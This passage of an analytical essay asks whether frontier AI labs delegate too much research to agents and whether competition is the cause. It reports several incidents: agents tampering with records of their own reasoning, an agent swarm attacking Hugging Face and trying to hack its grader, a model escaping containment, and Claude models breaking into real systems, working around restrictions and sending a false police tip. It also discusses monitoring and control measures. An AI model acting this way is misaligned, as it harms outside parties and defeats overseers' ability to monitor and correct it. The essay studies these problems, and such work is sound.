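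Chan also doubted that the safety tests labs publish before a release reflect how the labs themselves use their models. If a lab tests a model with all its safeguards running and then lets staff use it without some of them, the published results describe a safer system than the one doing the research. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said agents in one incident had tried to alter the records of their own reasoning. Chan added that the AI tools investigators used to go through the agents' records were "super, super unreliable." Tampering and unreliable tools are both problems for any system that relies on software to read transcripts afterward.

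OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled safeguards during the test in question, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models were also deliberately run without cybersecurity safeguards, for evaluation. It attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

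A lab that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has a good reason to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, because refusals can hide what it is able to do. Monitoring doesn't hide this, so the same reason doesn't justify switching it off. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models were also running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. The test environment was not closed, even though almost everything depended on that once both the refusals and the monitoring were gone.

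Safeguards can also be off by accident. In May 2025, Anthropic began using filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on 133 million chats with the company's contractors. The lapse did not involve AI agents doing research, but it shows that people can greatly overestimate the chance that a check catches an error if they wrongly assume the check is running.

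Anthropic found and published this mistake itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also draws attention to a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Even so, the August report left him slightly more positive about the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them. That is a fair point about Anthropic's honesty. A lab that publishes its failures will look worse than one that keeps quiet, and Toner and colleagues note that what outsiders know about automated AI research still depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

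### What Chan and colleagues want labs to disclose

The day before the briefing, Chan, Manning and a large group of co-authors published a paper on how governments could reduce that dependence. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that people may have little or no oversight of AI research once AI automates it. The authors want governments to require reports on

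- how much AI research AI carries out,
- how fast AI is progressing,
- how companies allocate their research spending, and
- whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

They would also place auditors inside the companies, so that a government would not have to rely on the reports alone.

The first three items overlap with what Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish voluntarily. The fourth would add the most because it separates important decisions from routine work. One lab might let agents lead 60% of its tasks but keep people in charge of every decision that shapes the next model, while another might let agents lead only 10%, including the choice of training data. An average across all tasks would make the second lab look more cautious.

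Because disclosure alone does not limit autonomy, GovAI also proposes that governments prepare to monitor high-stakes experiments and stop them if necessary, require companies to do automated research in isolated environments, and set safety requirements that a lab must meet before continuing. Isolation would reduce the harm an agent could do while working, but the agent could still damage the model it was helping to build.

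The authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so senior people at both companies have publicly called for outside supervision. OpenAI itself has written that whether and how to proceed with rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on its "ability to preserve human control".

Anthropic has already taken steps toward accepting embedded auditors. In October it gave six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review. But Anthropic still had the right to redact what METR published in November, and it used that right heavily.

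### Where the evidence shows over-delegation

A lab has delegated too much if it cannot justify the autonomy it grants, so missing evidence counts against the lab. It counts more when an agent could do more harm. Anthropic, for example, does not need a very precise error rate for an agent that draws charts in a closed sandbox. A person still supervises the results of most research that Claude leads, and nothing in METR's reviews suggests that a lab is reckless to let an agent write code that someone will read and test.

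The case for over-delegation is much stronger where agents could do serious damage and the usual checks were missing. Testing a dangerous model is part of AI research, and both companies let agents attempt difficult tasks over many steps with safeguards deliberately off. In its July incidents, Anthropic relied only on a barrier to keep its agents away from real systems, and it had not confirmed that the barrier worked. That meets the definition of over-delegation, and would have met it even if the agents had behaved well. Giving the unmonitored agents access to sensitive resources probably meets it too, though how serious this was depends on what they could have done with that access.

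Work that could affect the next model, such as preparing its training data or designing the tests it has to pass, falls between these cases. METR's doubts matter most for this work. The test for over-delegation uses the highest error rate that the evidence cannot rule out, which can be high even if the best guess is that the risk is low. If Anthropic cannot confidently rule out misalignment, it needs checks on this work that would succeed even if an agent tried to get around them. It is unclear whether Anthropic has such checks, because its published figures combine agents that can change training data with agents that can only read logs.

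Some of the evidence that would settle whether oversight has kept pace is private, but what METR has been able to report about it is less reassuring than what Anthropic has published. The withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, and the private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was closer to the company's threshold than the public wording implied. Two comparisons are not many, but they are a reason not to assume that the remaining private evidence is more reassuring than the public evidence.

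It is also hard to measure whether the gap is growing, because Anthropic's snapshot has no earlier figures for blocked actions or flagged transcripts. The best available evidence that it is growing is that the company raised its own estimate of misalignment risk between February and August. If its safeguards had improved as fast as its models' capabilities, the estimate should have stayed about the same. Anthropic may instead have become better at recognizing an existing risk, but in that case it was granting autonomy in February based on an estimate that was too low.

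## Whether competition is the cause

A lab can delegate too much even without rivals, so competition is to blame only if the lab would have been more careful without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had close rivals throughout 2025 and 2026. The indirect evidence suggests that competition was a fairly minor reason labs started using agents for research, but is a much bigger reason no lab will slow down for long on its own.

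### What labs would do without rivals

Agents are useful to a lab whether or not it has competitors. In the earlier example of a $300 research task, the lab delegates simply because the agent is cheaper.

Competition also cannot explain the wide gap in agent use between OpenAI's heaviest users and its typical researchers, since they work for the same company and face the same competitors. More likely, agents suit some kinds of work better, or some people have learned to get more out of them. Researchers' use of agents also rose along with the agents' success rates, which is consistent with people using agents more as they become more useful.

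Labs also hope that agents will make AI safer. OpenAI says it wants to automate research partly because an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and on defenses against dangerous AI. This motive is hard to separate from competition. With thirty years to solve alignment, people could do more of the work themselves. They need agents to do it quickly partly because someone else may build dangerous systems soon.

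Many people at the labs believe in what they are building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone who believes this, delay means more deaths even if nobody else is building AI. But the belief that the world is safer if careful people build powerful AI first makes sense only if less careful people are also trying to build it.

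Pressure to move quickly may also come from investors. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety concerns would delay its sale. According to the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second. A company losing that much would find delay expensive even if it had no competitors.

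These explanations make different predictions about a lab whose close rivals disappeared:

| Why the lab delegates | How much it would delegate without rivals | How carefully people would check |
|---|---|---|
| It fears losing to a rival | Less, or later | Much more carefully |
| Agents save time and money | About as much | About as carefully as now |
| It wants to automate safety research | About as much, with more of the work on safety | More carefully, because it has more time |
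| Its staff believe AI will do great good | Nearly as much | Somewhat more carefully, if they think the danger is serious |
| It needs to satisfy investors | About as much, until its funding is secure | About as carefully as now |

Most of the explanations predict a lot of delegation, so the amount of it is a poor test of the race argument. A lab's checks and its willingness to wait are more informative.

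### What people at the labs say

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people signed. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They did not ask for a pause, but asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

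The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, along with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. These people help decide how fast their companies move, so they should know what makes them reluctant to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

The statement is good evidence that senior people feel the pressure, but weaker evidence about over-delegation, because it concerns the speed of progress and not whether anyone reads an agent's work. Signing was also voluntary, and some people may have signed mainly because they wanted the government to prepare.

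Amodei's essay followed in September and gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents went after targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

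Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to outside evaluators, not to a limit on progress. We would expect this if competition is the obstacle, because outside evaluators barely slow a lab down, whereas a limit could make it fall behind its competitors. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he clearly wants to keep that advantage.

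The essay also contains some evidence against competition as the main cause. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that he only became convinced of the need to slow down in the few months before he wrote the essay. By then Anthropic had already delegated most of its code-writing to Claude. If he did not want to slow down while most of this was happening, competition cannot have stopped him from doing so. It may still have influenced his judgment, since people who would lose by slowing down have a reason to doubt that they need to.

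### Anthropic's reasons against pausing alone

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that if a careful lab pauses alone, less careful ones can catch up, which could leave everyone less safe. The pause would change which company leads, but it would not start the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. A joint pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Each lab would also have to verify that the others had stopped, but training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that kept going in secret might take the lead.

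Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if there were a way to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is the closest thing to a direct statement of what a lab would do if competition eased.

Martin says the labs see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. But Anthropic's prediction is closer to the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. If Anthropic is right about itself, inspectors who can confirm what each lab is doing might be enough to let the labs slow down. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, like the two-lab example with the smaller disaster, the labs would also need penalties.

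Anthropic may underestimate what a lab could achieve by pausing alone. A company that gave up billions of dollars in revenue because it thought its own technology was too dangerous would be far harder to ignore than one that published an essay. Governments might act sooner, and employees at other labs might press their managers to pause too. The pause could also fail in the way Anthropic fears, with customers moving to a competitor and the public losing interest within weeks. Nobody knows which would happen, because no leading lab has tried a complete and open-ended pause.

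### Competition as an excuse

Blaming competition suits a lab because it lets the lab call its own behavior dangerous without changing it. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, collected early criticisms of the employees' statement, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could, in theory, stop itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

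When a lab says that competition prevents it from slowing down, an undecided person should become only slightly more confident that this is true. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that competition is or is not the main thing preventing a slowdown. Labs would mention competition perhaps 90% of the time if it were the main obstacle, and perhaps 70% of the time if it weren't, because blaming competition makes them look better. Hearing a lab blame competition then raises the probability only from 50% to about 56%. The percentages are invented, but any explanation that a lab would give whether or not it was true has the same weakness.

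Other critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to hurt its competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants the government to require, and that restrictions on openly available models would push out smaller firms. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). He thought it too simple to see all regulation as either helping big companies or restraining them.

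The two accusations are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic warns about safety to beat its rivals, competition strongly affects its behavior. This would be a reason to distrust its policy proposals, but it would not show that Anthropic uses competition as an excuse.

One way to test whether competition is an excuse is to look at precautions that would barely slow a lab down. If only competition holds the lab back, it should already be taking them. Before its July tests, Anthropic could have checked that the test environment had no connection to the internet. This would have taken very little time compared with training a model, so no rival could have gained much from the delay. Competition might still have contributed indirectly if people were hurrying, but ordinary carelessness explains the failure at least as well.

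Cautious companies do not always lose out to their competitors, either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the companies it assessed. 刘 reports that Anthropic also had second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Customers may trust a careful company more, or Anthropic may have had better products. In either case, its safety work did not prevent it from overtaking its main competitor.

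### Safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

Written policy is better evidence than an essay in that a company's lawyers and managers have to agree on it. Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a published set of rules about which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with such a framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how their models compare with competitors' models.

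The clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is how much danger a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI or the models of two years ago, and both are useful for finding out what a new model changes. If the baseline is a competitor's current model, a company can conclude that its own model adds little danger because the competitor's is already dangerous. As of October 2025, the six companies used the idea in these ways:

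| Company | When the idea appeared | What the framework provided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023, for extreme emergencies only; more broadly from October 2024 | It might lower its precautions if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then call for US regulation. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its precautions if another developer's highly capable model lacked comparable ones and the change did not meaningfully raise overall risk. It would say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. |
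| Google DeepMind | February 2025; partly removed that September | It could adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered how much a model added to what people could already do with other tools, including openly available models. |
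| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered whether a model gave significantly more help than public research or existing tools. |

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their clauses by arguing, in much the same way, that one company's strict safeguards would not make the world much safer if someone else had already released a dangerous model without safeguards. None of the frameworks mentions the fear of falling behind, though Williams and colleagues suspect that companies have it in mind.

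To use such a clause responsibly, a company would have to work out how capable the competitor's model is, whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. This is difficult because companies struggle to measure even their own models and keep some of their safeguards secret. Some risks also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe product adds to the harm even if it is no more dangerous than the first.

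Standards could also slip gradually. If each company in turn allows 5% more risk than the last one and calls the increase too small to matter, the risk is 63% higher after ten increases. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would help, but its standard could still fall almost as far as its most careless competitor's.

The reasoning behind the clauses is especially weak for AI agents inside a lab. It makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already get dangerous instructions from one model gains little from a second. But if two labs each run an independent 5% risk that an agent escapes, the chance of at least one escape is almost 10%. A lab also can't easily see how well its competitors supervise their internal agents, so it could not know when the condition in its clause had been met.

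The clauses show that several labs wanted the right to take fewer precautions if their competitors did, but not that any lab has used it. Two months later, the review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several companies still measured risk against competitors, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. Companies often rewrite these documents, and Google DeepMind dropped one of its sentences about other developers after seven months. The 2025 wording therefore shows what the labs wanted then, but may not match their rules at the end of 2026.

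### OpenAI's pause

Labs' actions when caution sets them back are better evidence than their written statements. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. By the time of the announcement, the company had restarted some of this training, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

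OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that a model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help.

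*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources toward safety. It used smaller training runs and evaluations to check how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It also used computing power for monitoring. Programs now check a model's internal processing and tool use for signs of malicious activity and pass anything suspicious to more advanced programs, which alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out malice or pause the activity.

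This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. With the same number of chips, a lab that uses it can do about 17% less of that work than a rival that doesn't. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage when some of its investors were already unhappy that it was earning so much less than Anthropic. A simple version of the race argument implies the opposite, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is behind takes the biggest risks.

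The pause is easier to explain if labs limit delegation out of self-interest. OpenAI's agents had damaged its reputation and compromised its research infrastructure, so some of the harm fell on the company itself. The Astra evidence is more interesting because it was only preliminary and the model had not yet caused a disaster. The race argument depends on leaders responding to ambiguous evidence by granting more autonomy, but here they slowed some of the training.

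But the pause was a limited sacrifice. 刘 reports that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after the announcement. It also kept delegating research to agents, which its researchers were still using heavily in mid-August, at about the time of the pause.

OpenAI also had other reasons to look cautious. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) links the announcement to a threat of Senate action by Bernie Sanders. Some people online suspected the announcement was marketing, or thought a lab could use safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would have trouble telling such motives from concern about safety. But if the largest run was still promising, holding it back was a real sacrifice.

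A few weeks later, on September 6, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI published its figures on heavy agent use the same day, as Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman then told staff he was considering a voluntary pause together with other labs. OpenAI was by then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab with such a shortage can use any chips it frees from training to serve paying customers, which makes a pause somewhat cheaper.

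OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The new safeguards had not been enough, but OpenAI again stopped training after a failure instead of continuing as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Both pauses followed visible incidents, so they are much weaker evidence of what a lab would do about an agent that had only started to look suspicious.

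### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Anthropic also pulled back after its agents caused trouble. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

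Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, described more cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but called the two months it took Anthropic to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to *The Business Times* (2026).

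Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the evaluations less realistic and could hide problems that appear only when a model can reach real websites. The direct damage did not require such a strong response. Anthropic may have been worried about its reputation, particularly while preparing to sell shares, or about what a more capable model might do in the same situation. Either motive fits the self-interest view, and the second also fits a sincere concern for safety.

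The suspension is a weak test of the race argument, because running evaluations without internet access need not slow a lab's research. Some of the incidents also happened during internal use, which the suspension did not cover. A lab under competitive pressure would probably give up internet access for tests well before it gave up agents that speed up its work. Suspending those agents for a month would have been much stronger evidence that Anthropic was willing to fall behind.

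### Models that stay inside the lab

Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training. Axios did not say what share of employees held either view, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

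If the labs hold these models back, they give up revenue, which suggests that competition for customers does not override every other concern. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

Anthropic's second point matters most for delegation. Staff were also debating whether to use future frontier models only inside their companies, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. A lab that did this would lose some sales but could still get ahead of its rivals, and it would give its least trusted agents access to the next model. Holding back a release is therefore good evidence against a reckless race only if the lab also limits what the model does internally.

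A mixed explanation fits the labs' conduct up to late 2026 better than any single one. The labs adopted agents because agents helped, and they tightened controls after failures that hurt or embarrassed them. When their leaders came to think a longer slowdown was necessary, they made it conditional on what others did. The race argument explains this last step well but adds little to the explanation of the first two.

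### Antitrust law and China

An agreement between labs would reduce competitive pressure, but it might be illegal. Antitrust law restricts deals between competitors that limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) argued in June that antitrust law might prevent the verified pause Anthropic had suggested. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman's point means that antitrust law is only a partial excuse, because it may stop two labs from agreeing to train more slowly but does not stop either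 from reading more of its agents' work. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough to let the labs talk.

Chinese labs limit what even a legal agreement among American companies could achieve. If they are about seven months behind and keep up their present pace while the American labs drop to half speed, they catch up after 14 months. The American labs would make seven months' progress in that time, so the slowdown would gain them only seven extra months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. To get that much time without losing the lead, the United States would need China to slow down too, or need to widen the gap in some other way.

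The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. The more Chinese developers learn from American models, the more a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, and the longer the lead would last. Seven months is also much longer than the two-week pause OpenAI announced in August. Fear of China is a reason not to stop for years, but it doesn't explain why a lab couldn't take a few more weeks to check what its agents have done.
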